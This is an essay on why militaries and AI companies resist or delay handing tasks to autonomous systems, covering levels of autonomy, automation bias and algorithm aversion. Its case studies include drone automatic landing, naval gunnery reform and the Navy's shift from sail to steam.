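# Occupational resistance to autonomous systems in militaries and AI companies, and the human roles that remain

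## What it means to hand a task to an autonomous system

Armed forces and the companies that build advanced AI models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, must decide how much of their own work to give to machines. They sometimes keep people on a task long after a machine could do it, and sometimes hand a task over before it is safe. Technical limits, legal duties and prudence explain part of this. The interests of the people who do the work may explain another part, because in a handover they can lose a skill they are proud of, a promotion, or their standing in an organisation that has always done the job by hand.

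What people accept or refuse varies a great deal from case to case. People call an uncrewed aircraft a drone whether a pilot steers it remotely or hands the flying to software. In Ukraine, a drone pilot steers a small aircraft into its target over a video link. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, count three to six people behind one such strike, among them a pilot for each drone, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides to attack. By contrast, the trade news site ExecutiveGov reported that in October 2026 the pilot of an American F-22 fighter gave an uncrewed jet broad orders and left its software to work out the manoeuvres.

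### Delegation, use, automation and remote control

Delegation means giving a machine authority to act or decide on a task. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how people work with AI agents, points out that people instruct agents in loose, everyday language, so they also hand over much of the say in how to do the task. This matters more with current systems than with older ones. An autonomous system is a machine that can use that latitude to choose its own steps toward a goal without a person directing each one.

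The *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, defines autonomy (in wording that the contractor Cougaar Software reproduces) as the result of delegating a decision to an authorised entity. On this view, a machine becomes autonomous when someone grants it authority, not when it leaves the factory. The attitudes of the people who grant that authority matter because they can also refuse.

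*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, uses a broader definition, in which good delegation also transfers responsibility and accountability. That may be a sound ideal, but it doesn't describe militaries or AI companies well. An officer who lets software choose a route still answers for the mission, and a developer who lets an AI system write a change still has their name on it. A good deal of reluctance starts because people hand over authority but remain accountable, and the narrower definition keeps that mismatch visible.

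A person can use a machine without delegating anything to it, as when someone asks a chatbot what an error message means. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, distinguish what AI could do, what the available tools make possible, what workers use AI for, and what they have committed to it by building it into a routine. To measure commitment, they took roughly 888,000 instruction files that people had written for AI agents and published on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and compared them by meaning with nearly 18,000 descriptions of tasks in American occupations. Commitment followed technical capability more closely than it followed chatbot use. Commitment rose with pay among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but fell as pay rose among those that require a master's degree or more.

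Lee and colleagues allow that the last result may reflect well-paid professionals guarding their work, but they also suggest that such work may be hard to specify in advance. Their data cannot separate the two explanations. Most of the people who publish these files are also technically sophisticated early adopters, so a file that matches a lawyer's task may not come from a lawyer. Evidence in the index that somebody has built a routine therefore doesn't show that the occupation has adopted it.

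Automation has a stricter meaning. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) describes automated equipment as following rules that allow no deviation, with an operator making every decision the rules do not cover. A script that runs the same tests every night is automated, whereas a coding agent (an AI system that reads and changes software over many steps) is autonomous if it works out for itself which tests the software needs.

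A remotely piloted aircraft may have no autonomy at all, because remote control concerns only where the person sits. An aircraft with a pilot in the cockpit can still make some decisions autonomously. Ground-proximity systems used to sound an alarm and leave the response to the pilot. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022), a paper on software for executive coaching, mentions that their successor, automatic ground collision avoidance, takes control if the pilot does not act. The US Department of Defense's directive on such weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), accordingly covers autonomous functions in armed vehicles whether people operate them remotely or from on board.

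The distinction limits what we can learn about autonomy from the history of drones, which is mostly about taking the pilot out of the aircraft. Air forces that resisted remotely piloted aircraft were resisting the loss of the cockpit. A person on the ground still flew the aircraft, and a person still decided whether to fire. Even in Ukraine, where CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, most drones depend on a continuous link to an operator. The older record is therefore indirect evidence about autonomy. It shows how aviators reacted to losing a part of the job they valued, but pilots might mind losing the decision more than they minded losing the seat, or less if the new role puts them in command of several aircraft.

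### Five levels and two boundaries

Researchers long assumed that a task had to go entirely to either the person or the machine. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep the operator involved. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had shown why that matters in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). They automated a navigation task with an expert system and studied what happened when the system failed. People with a poor grasp of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure, and the amount of control they had kept beforehand was a major factor in how much of that grasp they lost.

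Their scale has five levels, ordered by who decides and who acts. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) adapted it for a survey of developers at Microsoft, and the table follows that version.

| Level | Who decides | Who acts | A military task | A software task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. None | Person | Person | A pilot steers a drone by hand to a target on the video feed | A senior developer mentors a new colleague |
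| 2. Decision support | Person | Person, with suggestions from the machine | Software marks a possible vehicle on the feed and the pilot decides what to do | An AI model comments on a design, which the developer then revises |
| 3. Consensual | Person, whose approval is required | Machine and person | An uncrewed jet releases a weapon once a person has approved it | A coding agent writes a change that takes effect once a developer signs off |
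| 4. Monitored | Machine, subject to a veto | Machine | A defensive weapon selects and engages incoming missiles unless its operator overrides it | An agent scans for the source of a fault and proceeds unless a developer stops it |
| 5. Full automation | Machine | Machine | A weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets and nobody can intervene | An agent builds and runs tests from a manager's description |

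Two of the steps matter most. The action boundary lies between levels 2 and 3, where the machine goes from only advising to producing the work, subject to a person's approval. The decision boundary lies between levels 3 and 4, where an optional veto replaces that required approval. Although a person is still watching at level 4, the work goes through if they do nothing, whereas at level 3 it waits for their approval.

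Real cases can be hard to assign to a level. The U.S. Air Force reported in July 2026 that an uncrewed jet had fired a missile at a digital target with human oversight of the weapon's release. That is level 3 if someone had to approve the shot and level 4 if someone could only have stopped it, and "oversight" could mean either. Older research is also hard to place because the meaning of level 3 has changed. In the table in *A Glance into the Future of Human Computer Interactions* (2011), the machine highlights a recommended option and the operator agrees or picks another. In the version Choudhuri and colleagues use, the machine has already produced the work by the time the person is asked.

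American military definitions fit the scale fairly well. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so it covers levels 4 and 5 and begins at the decision boundary. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which briefs US lawmakers, notes that these definitions depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on how sophisticated the weapon is, and that no definition is internationally agreed. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, even Americans routinely conflate the related terms. A presidential memorandum of June 2026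 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

Slides from the Defense Science Board recommend abandoning the effort to define levels of autonomy. One good reason to doubt such scales is that a single machine can operate at several levels at once. The coaching software in *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* is at the highest of ten levels for gathering and analysing information and at the lowest for deciding and acting. The same can be true of a weapon system. CSIS wants the Pentagon's definition to cover the software that assigns targets as well as the munition that hits them. This makes sense, because a commander might approve every strike, which is level 3, from a list that software had drawn up unaided.

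Choudhuri and colleagues chose a single scale to compare very different kinds of work, and it does that well enough. A level on the scale should be assigned to a task, never to a machine as a whole. Choosing the targets and approving the strike are then two tasks, each with its own level.

### Occupations and their claims to work

Researchers who measure how much work AI could do treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks, which can differ sharply in how easily a machine could do them. This explains why a handover usually takes only part of a job. The sociologist Andrew Abbott offers the most useful idea for explaining why people object, which the task view does not address.

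Abbott calls the link between a profession and its work jurisdiction, and professions compete for it. *A Disputed Hegemony*, a history of Dutch neurosurgery, summarises Abbott as arguing that a profession wins control of a task by convincing outsiders that its members do it better than anyone else, often by redefining the problem so that it falls within the profession's own field. *Muscling in and Making Space*, a study of surgical care for older people, lists the rewards of winning as control over clients, authority in the division of labour, and status. A contest can end with one profession in exclusive control, with one subordinate to the other, or with the two dividing the work by type of client or by function.

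The people who back a machine claim jurisdiction, not the machine itself. They may be the engineers who build it or a group of operators who could run it with less training than the incumbents needed. The outcomes that Abbott described for rival professions also occur with machines. A fighter pilot who gives orders to an uncrewed jet has accepted a settlement by subordination, with the pilot in charge, and so has a developer who signs off on an agent's changes. That settlement is harder to maintain beyond the decision boundary, because the person no longer has the final say by default.

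*Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* applies Abbott's ideas to AI. It agrees with scholars who hold that expertise exists in relations between people and can't be written down and separated from its social setting. If they are right, matching a specialist on a test does not show that a machine can replace the specialist. That will sometimes be true, but it is also what a threatened occupation would like to hear, so the claim needs evidence in each case.

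### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have prompted a check. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which inexperienced readers of mammograms rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Bias may not explain the whole 60-point gap, because some of the images in the second group may have been harder and the comparison is not with readers working alone. Still, a human check that fails four times in five when the machine errs offers little protection, and approval at level 3 is useful only to the extent that the person approving pays attention.

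The opposite error is undue distrust, which means rejecting or overriding a machine's output when the evidence supports it. Tomašev and colleagues call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do, and they note that people quickly withdraw trust after an unexpected error. In 2016 the Defense Science Board put trust at the centre of military adoption. It asked that systems be reliable and that people be able to tell, while a system is running, whether it is still within its competence.

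Undue distrust is easy to confuse with occupational resistance, which is reluctance to delegate because of what a handover would do to an occupation's work, standing or careers. Undue distrust comes from underrating the machine, so better information should correct it. A pilot or developer who rates the machine accurately can still resist because it is good enough to do their job, and better information might even strengthen that resistance.

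### Why compare militaries with AI companies

Militaries and AI companies both get capable systems early. AI companies can use a new model on their own software before any customer sees it, and armed forces commission machines that nobody else may own. In both, the people best placed to judge a machine often belong to the occupation it could displace. For example, an Air Force test and evaluation squadron took part in the F-22 flight, and the engineers who assess a coding agent at an AI company write code for a living. Their expertise is indispensable, but they also have a stake in the result.

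Militaries and AI companies differ greatly, most obviously in the use of lethal force. The Department of Defense requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that they follow the law of war, treaties and rules of engagement. The word "appropriate" is open to interpretation, and the requirement does not mean that a human must approve every shot. But an AI company faces much less outside law about who must approve a change to its software. An officer who keeps a decision in human hands may therefore be acting only out of duty, which is less often true of a developer.

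Rank also affects who decides whether to use an autonomous system. A commander can order a unit to use a machine or forbid its use, whereas many developers decide for themselves, task by task, how much work to give an agent.

Militaries also adopt autonomous systems more slowly than software developers do. The US Air Force plans to have 500 of its new uncrewed jets ready for combat by 2032, according to ExecutiveGov. By July 2026, public GitHub repositories already held about 3.8 million instruction files for agents, in the count that Lee and colleagues started from, which included duplicates and unusable files. War can narrow this gap. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map volunteers made for soldiers in Donbas, and it grew one application at a time as the fighting required.

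From here on, "AI company" means an organisation that builds advanced AI models, and "software developer" means anyone who writes software, at any employer. Many of the best surveys cover developers in general, or developers at one large firm. Choudhuri and colleagues, for example, studied 448 people at Microsoft, which employs more than 50,000 developers across a wide range of products. Such surveys barely cover the work of training models, testing them for dangerous abilities or deciding when to release them. What developers say about handing over code is direct evidence about coding, which AI companies share with other employers, but it is only an analogy, and perhaps a loose one, for tasks specific to AI companies.

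## How to tell occupational resistance from justified caution

People who delay handing a task to an autonomous system usually say the system isn't safe enough. A pilot who has watched landing software fail in a crosswind will say this, and so will a pilot who wants to keep the part of the job that other pilots admire. Both may be sincere, so stated reasons are weak evidence of motive. It is more useful to ask what would have to change before the objectors would accept the system.

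### Four causes of a stalled handover

Justified caution is reluctance based on evidence about the machine's performance, the effort needed to check it, or the harm an error would do. It can look the same from outside as obedience to a law or occupational resistance, but each explanation leads to different predictions.

| Cause | Where people should be most reluctant | What should change their minds |
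|---|---|---|
| The machine is not good enough | Tasks where it often fails, or where a failure does great harm | A better machine, or better evidence about this one |
| Checking it costs too much | Tasks where mistakes are hard to spot | A cheaper check, even if the machine stays the same |
| Law or liability forbids it | Wherever the rule applies, on dull tasks as much as prized ones | A new rule, or a change in who answers for errors |
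| An occupation stands to lose | Tasks that bring its members standing, pay or promotion | A settlement that protects their position |

People tend to overlook how long it takes to check a system's work. Suppose a developer needs an hour to write a change by hand. A coding agent writes it instantly and gets it right four times in five, but the developer needs 50 minutes to be sure, and has to spend the full hour when the agent is wrong. The average comes to 62 minutes, so refusing the agent is sensible even though it is usually right. If an automatic test cuts the check to 10 minutes, the average falls to 22 with the same agent and error rate, and the developer would need another reason to refuse.

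A programme's delay often has several causes at once, so the realistic aim is to estimate how much of the delay each one explains. In a Carnegie Endowment report on the obstacles to military AI, Steckler lists cultural inertia separately from technical problems, testing requirements and oversight constraints, all of which can affect the same programme.

### Tests that separate them

Someone who objects to a machine's error rate should be satisfied by a lower one. If the objector responds to new evidence by switching from crosswinds to signal delay and then to cost, without ever changing their conclusion, the original objection probably wasn't the real one. This test can be unfair to people who have good reason to doubt the evidence, for example because it all comes from the manufacturer.

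It also helps to ask people who know the work but would lose nothing by the change, such as accident investigators or pilots in another service. The general public is less useful because it doesn't know the work. Some outsiders would gain from the change, such as a manufacturer that wants the sale or a procurement chief who wants the savings.

Comparing the tasks people will and won't hand to an autonomous system can show whether they are guarding risky tasks or prized ones. Many tasks, such as landing an aircraft, are both, so the informative cases are tasks that are only one or the other. A developer who lets an agent alter a live customer database but won't let it sketch the design of a new feature is not ranking tasks by risk.

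The most revealing test is whether objectors block work that would fix the problem they raise. A person who truly worries that an autonomous system can't handle crosswinds should want someone to build and test one that can. Blocking that work doesn't prove occupational resistance, though, because the same money might do more good elsewhere.

### Who lands the drone

The US Army and Air Force came close to running an experiment on this question. An article in War on the Rocks describes the Army's Gray Eagle and the Air Force's Predator as virtually indistinguishable to a layperson. Enlisted soldiers operated the Gray Eagle, which took off and landed by itself, while officers flew the Predator and landed it by hand.

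Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009) explains how the Army's landing system worked. A small ground radar tracked a transponder on the aircraft, and software sent the speed, pitch and roll commands that kept it on its glide path. If a gust pushed the aircraft outside set limits, the software broke off the approach and started another. A Predator pilot had to manage the same approach through a narrow camera view. Brigadier General Guy Walsh, who commanded the Air Force wing at Kandahar, said that flying a very light Predator in a strong crosswind at the end of a mission was almost like flying a paper airplane.

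In April 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's departing head of procurement, accused the Air Force of resisting his order to fit automatic landing. *Young Slams AF Over UAV Dough* (2009) gives his office's figures. The Air Force had bought 195 Predators since 1994 and lost 65 in Class A accidents, the most serious grade. Human error caused 36 percent of those losses, and about 15 percent of the losses happened during landing. Young put the avoidable share at about a sixth, according to Malenic's *Pentagon Raps Air Force For Omitting Auto-Landing Feature On Predator Drones*. A defence official told Stars and Stripes that roughly half of the human-error losses came in the landing phase, or about 18 percent of all losses.

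These estimates agree fairly well, at 10 to 12 aircraft lost in about fifteen years. At the $3 million to $4 million apiece that Young quoted, the Air Force lost roughly $30 million to $48 million to landings. That's much less than one might guess from his headline charge that a third of the fleet had been lost. Nobody had yet estimated the cost of refitting the fleet.

Young's contrast with the Army was weaker still. He said the Army had lost "an insignificant fraction" of its drones, but his spokesman admitted that the office had no comparable crash data for the Shadow, the smaller Army drone Young had held up as the model. *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), a study for the Federal Aviation Administration, has better figures. It sorts accidents by cause for the Shadow, which lands automatically, and for the Army's older Hunter, which a pilot lands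 by hand while standing beside the runway. *These two drones are leaders in accident rates* (C4ISRNET, 2018) gives counts for the Gray Eagle, and *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* (Koch, 2021), written for the Army's safety centre, gives a later breakdown.

| Aircraft and how it lands | Accidents | Landing | Human error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter (Army), by hand | 32, to April 2004 | 7 pilot errors (22%) | 47% | Williams |
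| Shadow (Army), automatically | 24, to April 2004 | 6 landing-system failures (25%) | 21% | Williams |
| Predator (Air Force), by hand | 65 Class A, 1994 to 2009 | About 15% | 36% | *Young Slams AF Over UAV Dough* |
| Gray Eagle (Army), automatically | 54, of which 35 Class A, 2011 to 2017 | No figure | 41%, over about 2017 to 2021 | C4ISRNET; Koch |

The Hunter and the Shadow are the fairest comparison because the same service flew both. The Shadow lands automatically, and the share of its accidents that involved human error was less than half the Hunter's. The share that involved landing was nearly the same, because failures of the landing system replaced pilots' mistakes. But these are shares of accidents, and the number of landings is unknown, so automatic landing could have made every landing far safer and still left the proportions unchanged.

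Comparisons between the two services are much less reliable. Class A depends on the cost of the damage, and a Shadow is so cheap that the Army could wreck one without reaching the threshold. C4ISRNET counted 271 Shadow accidents, only one of them in Class A, a collision with a transport plane. Accident rates also generally fall as a fleet accumulates flying hours, as Jaussi and Hoffmann (2018) point out in *Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates*. The Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 hours in the five years to 2005, against 1.6 for the crewed A-10 attack aircraft, but by then the A-10 fleet had flown more than 4 million hours and the Predators about 140,000. The Gray Eagle also came later than the Predator and could benefit from its lessons.

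What counts as "human error" also varies. The studies that Jaussi and Hoffmann review attribute 42 to 79 percent of accidents, mostly of Predators, to it, depending on the years and the method. So we can't conclude from the Gray Eagle's 41 percent that its operators are worse than the Predator's pilots, only that people still cause accidents with an aircraft that lands itself. In Koch's examples, crews failed to load terrain data, ignored an ice warning and skipped items on a checklist. Engines caused at least 11 of the Gray Eagle's 35 Class A accidents, which no landing software would have prevented.

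The accident record therefore can't settle whether the Air Force was wrong to keep landing by hand. The tests do somewhat better.

Performance evidence alone did not persuade the Air Force to adopt automatic landing. In 2009 it had respectable reasons, which Air & Space Forces Magazine described. The Pentagon had told the service to put as many patrols over Iraq and Afghanistan as possible, and it was flying 35 at once. No automatic landing system existed for the Predator, and the one on the Air Force's larger Global Hawk was too heavy. The service had also moved landing crews into the war zone, which removed a leading contributor to landing accidents, the delay on satellite signals from the United States. Malenic reported that an officer who coordinated the service's drone programmes promised automatic landing would come eventually.

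By September 2013 the Gray Eagle had completed 20,000 automatic launches and recoveries, according to a manufacturer's announcement in Unmanned Systems Technology (2013). The Air Force held out against automatic takeoff and landing until 2015. Aviation Week's *USAF Embraces U.S. Army Model Of Automated UAV Takeoff, Landing* attributes the change to trouble with training and keeping drone pilots. A Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, first landed itself for the Air Force in 2018, according to FlightGlobal, and the Predator retired that year. The programme office finished testing in October 2020, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *MQ-9 Program Office completes ATLC testing*. A test squadron declared the system ready in July 2021, according to Air Combat Command, twelve years after Young's complaint. Procurement is slow everywhere, but the Air Force changed its position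 when it ran short of pilots, which is hard to reconcile with an objection about safety.

Other groups of aviators had accepted automatic landing long before. Airlines have used it since the mid-1960s, Jaussi and Hoffmann note, and the Navy certified a system for landing F/A-18 fighters on carriers in 1984. Their acceptance does not prove that the equipment would have suited a light, slow drone in a gale, but it suggests that a general objection to automatic landing reflected one group's narrow outlook.

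The Air Force's Global Hawk is hard to reconcile with the view that prudence explains the delay in giving the Predator automatic landing. The Global Hawk landed itself from the start, although it cost $20 million per aircraft against $2.4 million for a Predator, in Williams's figures. A service worried chiefly about the risk of automatic landing would have been most careful with the more expensive aircraft. One difference is that Global Hawk crews had never flown by hand, since they monitored a route that planners had programmed in advance, whereas the Predator had a joystick and rudder pedals. The Air Force also treated the two aircraft differently when Congress told it to train enlisted drone pilots. According to two officers writing in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, it opened only the Global Hawk to them, although that programme already had more officer pilots than it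 needed. Another explanation for part of the difference is that engineers designed automatic landing into the Global Hawk but would have had to fit it into the Predator's existing design.

The record is mixed on whether the Air Force blocked the fix. Young said the Air Force left automatic landing out of its budget after he had ordered it. But it did pay for another remedy, the crews in the war zone, which reduced accidents and kept pilots at the controls. Wartime demand and the lack of a suitable system seem enough to explain the first few years, but they explain the later ones less well. Occupational resistance probably accounts for some of the difference. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*, a spokesperson for the unit that trains Reaper crews says a human crew must still be there to ensure safety of flight.

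### Gunfire at sea

The US Navy's response to a new way of aiming guns is an older case with a much clearer result. No machine took over a decision, so the case is relevant to how experts reject an improvement but not to delegation. Gunners on a rolling ship used to wait for the roll to bring the sights onto the target, then guess when to fire. In 1898 the British captain Percy Scott had his gunners keep the sights on the target throughout the roll by constantly raising and lowering the gun. His ship's annual gunnery score rose sixfold, according to Naval Gazing (2017).

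American naval gunnery was dismal at the time. *American Gunnery*, a 1909 press report, says that 98 percent of the Navy's shots missed at the battle of Santiago in 1898, on a clear day with a smooth sea. Alternate Timelines' *Spanish American lessons learned forgotten* reproduces the best-known comparison, by the historian Elting Morison. In 1899 five American ships each fired for five minutes at an old lightship 1,600 yards away and hit its sails twice in total. Six years later, at the same range, one naval gunner hit a 75-by-25-foot target fifteen times in a minute, and half of his shots landed in a bull's eye 50 inches square.

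That is a nearly 190-fold improvement per minute of firing, far more than the 3,000 percent Morison quotes for the British and American navies as a whole, presumably because his example compares a squadron with one outstanding gunner.

Lieutenant William Sims learned the method from Scott and sent report after report to Washington. At first, Morison writes, officials ignored him. Then they replied that American equipment was as good as British, so any fault must lie with the officers who trained the gun crews. Finally they declared continuous aim impossible, citing a test in which men at the Washington Navy Yard could not work the elevating gear fast enough to match a ship's roll. But they had run the test on dry land, and at sea a heavy gun tends to hold its position while the deck moves beneath it, so the gunner needs less effort to keep it on target. Sims eventually wrote to President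 Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home and put him in charge of target practice.

The Navy's officials fail nearly every test. They moved from one objection to the next as the evidence came in, a president with no stake in the Bureau of Ordnance sided against them, and the trial they ran could not have come out in Sims's favour. Still, Morison counted honest disbelief among their motives, along with attachment to their equipment and to the society of the ship. The doubters were also partly right about big guns. Naval Gazing notes that continuous aim worked at first only on guns of up to about 9.2 inches, because crews could not elevate anything heavier quickly enough.

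### The circular case against the Reaper

Objectors reason in a circle when they set up a test so that the new method must fail. In 2020 War on the Rocks' *Synchronizing Change and Air Force Culture* accused the Air Force of a different kind of circular reasoning. The Air Force had argued that the Reaper had no place in a war against a major power. According to the article, the service seemed intent on refusing to buy commercially available modifications that would address each of its concerns, and then called the aircraft unviable because it lacked them.

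The article's anecdote about a general follows the same pattern. He told an audience of aircrew that the Air Force's pilot training system was rigid and outdated. When a colonel then suggested retraining drone crews to fill the shortage of fighter pilots, the general rejected the idea, citing the constraints of the system he had just proposed to replace.

If the charge is accurate, it is about the strongest evidence of resistance one could find, because an objector who controls whether performance improves can keep the objection from ever being met. To prove it, one would have to list the concerns, match each with a modification and its cost, and show that a Reaper with all the modifications would survive. The last step is the hard one, because the Reaper cruises at about 220 knots and no add-on will make it fast. An air force could reasonably consider it a waste of money to improve an aircraft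 it expects an enemy to shoot down. The reasoning is circular only if the modifications would have made the aircraft good enough and the Air Force declined to find out.

### Distrust among people with nothing to lose

People without a stake often judge machines unfairly, contrary to what all of this assumes, so distrust should count as a separate cause.

The soldiers who direct air strikes from the ground are a good group to study because drones don't threaten their jobs. For *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) surveyed about 450 of these controllers and observers from all the American services between 2014 and early 2015. They asked which kind of aircraft respondents would prefer for a strike in various scenarios. In a War on the Rocks reply, Jon Askonas and Colby Howard dispute scenarios in the survey and quote the finding that 63 percent of respondents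 preferred a crewed aircraft in them.

Macdonald and Schneider separate confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use one. They expected experience to build trust but could not show that it did. Controllers who had directed armed drones in combat did not differ significantly in their preferences from those who hadn't. Those who had worked with drones more than average leaned slightly towards them, but this difference wasn't significant either. The preference for drones was twice as high among controllers who had more contact than usual with drone pilots, but the difference narrowly missed even a lenient threshold for significance (p = 0.11). The average respondent had worked with drones in only 20 percent of strikes, so the survey may have included too few controllers with extensive drone experience to detect an effect. It also used a snowball sample,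 in which respondents recruit one another, so it may have missed people outside the recruiters' circles.

The controllers' preference for crewed aircraft may have been about performance rather than pilots. According to an article in War on the Rocks, more than 100 controllers wrote in a favourite aircraft unprompted, and 48 percent of them named the A-10, a slow crewed aircraft built specifically to support troops on the ground. The runner-up had 13 percent. Controllers who pick the A-10 over faster crewed jets are choosing the aircraft they think does this job best, which is ordinary caution about performance.

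Critics of the survey expected the distrust to fade. Askonas and Howard say from their own experience that controllers who work with drone crews come to trust them. Another reply in War on the Rocks suggests that the data were already out of date, citing a unit commander in the battle for Raqqa who spoke of endless demand for Predators and Reapers although other aircraft were available. CNAS's *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018) also argued that troops would learn to trust drones. The Raqqa evidence is suggestive, but it comes from an Air Force news release, and troops in a street battle will ask for any aircraft that can stay overhead. In any case, the survey measures distrust of remote pilots, and troops could well distrust software more.

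Laboratory experiments test distrust of software more directly. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people make forecasts, such as how well business students would do on their course. The participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen how the model performed were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it forecast better than the human. They forgave a person's mistakes more readily than the model's. In later experiments, the three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

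This seriously complicates any attempt to detect resistance by presenting performance evidence. Participants in an experiment have no profession to defend, yet seeing a better but imperfect machine at work still put them off. A pilot who stays unconvinced after a demonstration may be reacting the same way. The later result offers a way to tell distrust of the machine from fear of losing the work, since a little control should reassure someone who is merely distrustful but will do less for someone who fears being replaced.

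People can also trust AI too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. If officers respond the same way, a short introductory course might replace too little trust with too much. However, the participants were members of the public at a screen, and officers' training and responsibilities could change the pattern.

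### When distrust is well founded

Soldiers' distrust of automated weapons can be based on real failures, so it should not be treated as a bias for training to remove. Early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's highly automated Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 (CNAS, 2017), which gave aviators in that war good reason to be wary of such weapons.

Predator pilots also had grounds for caution. Williams lists faults in the aircraft's autopilot that investigators had identified by 2004. The main display did not show whether the autopilot was on. While it was on, the pilot's stick had no effect, and switching it off required going through four menus, which took about seven seconds. A pilot who had used that autopilot near the ground might reasonably have refused to let its makers automate the landing.

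Automatic landing also produced some strange accidents. In one that Williams describes, a Shadow was damaged when its landing system failed, and the crew sent it a command to stop its engine. Its antenna was damaged, so it never received the command, which stayed in the control station's software awaiting an acknowledgement. When the same station took over a second Shadow that was coming in to land, it sent the waiting command to that aircraft. The second Shadow's engine stopped, and it crashed too.

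## Professional identity and the tasks people keep

A pilot who trusted the autopilot completely might still want to land by hand, because landing is part of what makes someone a pilot. The claim about identity is that people keep for themselves the tasks that define them, even when they accept that a machine could do those tasks. That acceptance matters because, if people kept only the tasks they thought machines did badly, justified caution would be enough to explain their behaviour.

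### Identity, enjoyment, skill and self-interest

*Role and Identity Work of Software Engineering Professionals* (Melegati, 2026) uses a common definition of professional identity as the attributes, skills, beliefs, values and experiences by which people define themselves in a professional role. Researchers call the effort of forming, repairing or abandoning such an identity "identity work". A mismatch between the job and the person's idea of it tends to trigger this effort.

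Two theories with similar names describe how identity affects behaviour. Identity theory is about a person's roles, such as pilot, officer and parent, some of which matter more than others to their sense of who they are. Social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner set out in 1979, holds that people draw part of their self-respect from belonging to a group and so favour it over its rivals. Identity theory predicts that a pilot will miss flying, whoever or whatever takes over the controls, while social identity theory predicts that the loss will hurt most when another group gains by it.

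Identity is distinct from enjoyment, skill and self-interest, though they usually occur together. A naval aviator may dread landing on a carrier at night and still regard it as what separates her from other pilots. If she turned down a machine that could do it for her, enjoyment couldn't be the reason. A senior developer may know she is a poor mentor and still believe that training junior colleagues is what senior developers are for. If an employer guaranteed a developer's job, title and pay for life on condition that a coding agent wrote all the code, a developer who refused would have no material interest to protect, though her reason might be that she likes writing code rather than that she identifies with it.

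### From sail to steam

*Removed from the Cockpit* (Clark, 2022), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, applies both theories to the US Navy's slow change from sail to steam and compares the officers who resisted it with pilots who now face uncrewed aircraft. Line officers, who were eligible to command, controlled a sailing ship's movement by directing the sailors who worked the sails. Steam moved that control below decks, to engineers. The first American steam warship dates from 1815, and the Navy was routinely building steamers by the 1850s, but its ocean-going fleet kept its sails until the 1880s. Clark retells this history in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Unmanned Future Threatens Pilot Identity*.

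Her strongest evidence is the treatment of the steamship Wampanoag. In 1869 a board controlled by line officers condemned it and the rest of its class as "scarcely more than naval trash". The board reasoned from earlier designs that the ship would be hard to steer and would roll in bad weather, but the Navy had already tried it in bad weather and found it steady and easy to handle. At 16 knots it was also the fastest ship in the world. Caution about performance does not explain why the board held to a prediction that a trial had contradicted.

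A navy could still have had good reasons to keep its sails, because coal was expensive and a steamer far from a friendly port could run out of it. Clark's article doesn't weigh cost or range against identity. It does point out that merchant fleets and other navies adopted steam sooner, which suggests that the machinery was good enough, although a merchant ship on a fixed route could count on finding coal. The thesis adds that naval leaders ordered ships to use sail in preference to steam, so some of the officers who avoided steam were following orders.

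In 1878 more than 300 line officers, from ensigns to rear admirals, signed a letter to the Secretary of the Navy. They blamed their conflict with engineers and other staff on the staff, who they said resented their "inevitable secondary importance" to the officers who commanded. This argument is about rank and does not depend on any attachment to sailing ships. It supports social identity theory and Abbott's account of occupations competing for jurisdiction better than it supports the claim that people keep the tasks that define them.

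Clark's article also describes DASH, an uncrewed helicopter that the Navy flew from its destroyers in the 1960s to hunt submarines. Naval aviators wanted no part of it, so ships' officers operated it as a side duty, often with little training and for a few months at a time. Congress stopped funding it once crewed helicopters could do the job. The aviators' disdain may have damaged the programme in a way that looked like a technical failing, because an aircraft is likely to perform badly when undertrained part-timers operate it. But Congress may also have simply preferred crewed helicopters because they were better.

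### Battleships and aircraft

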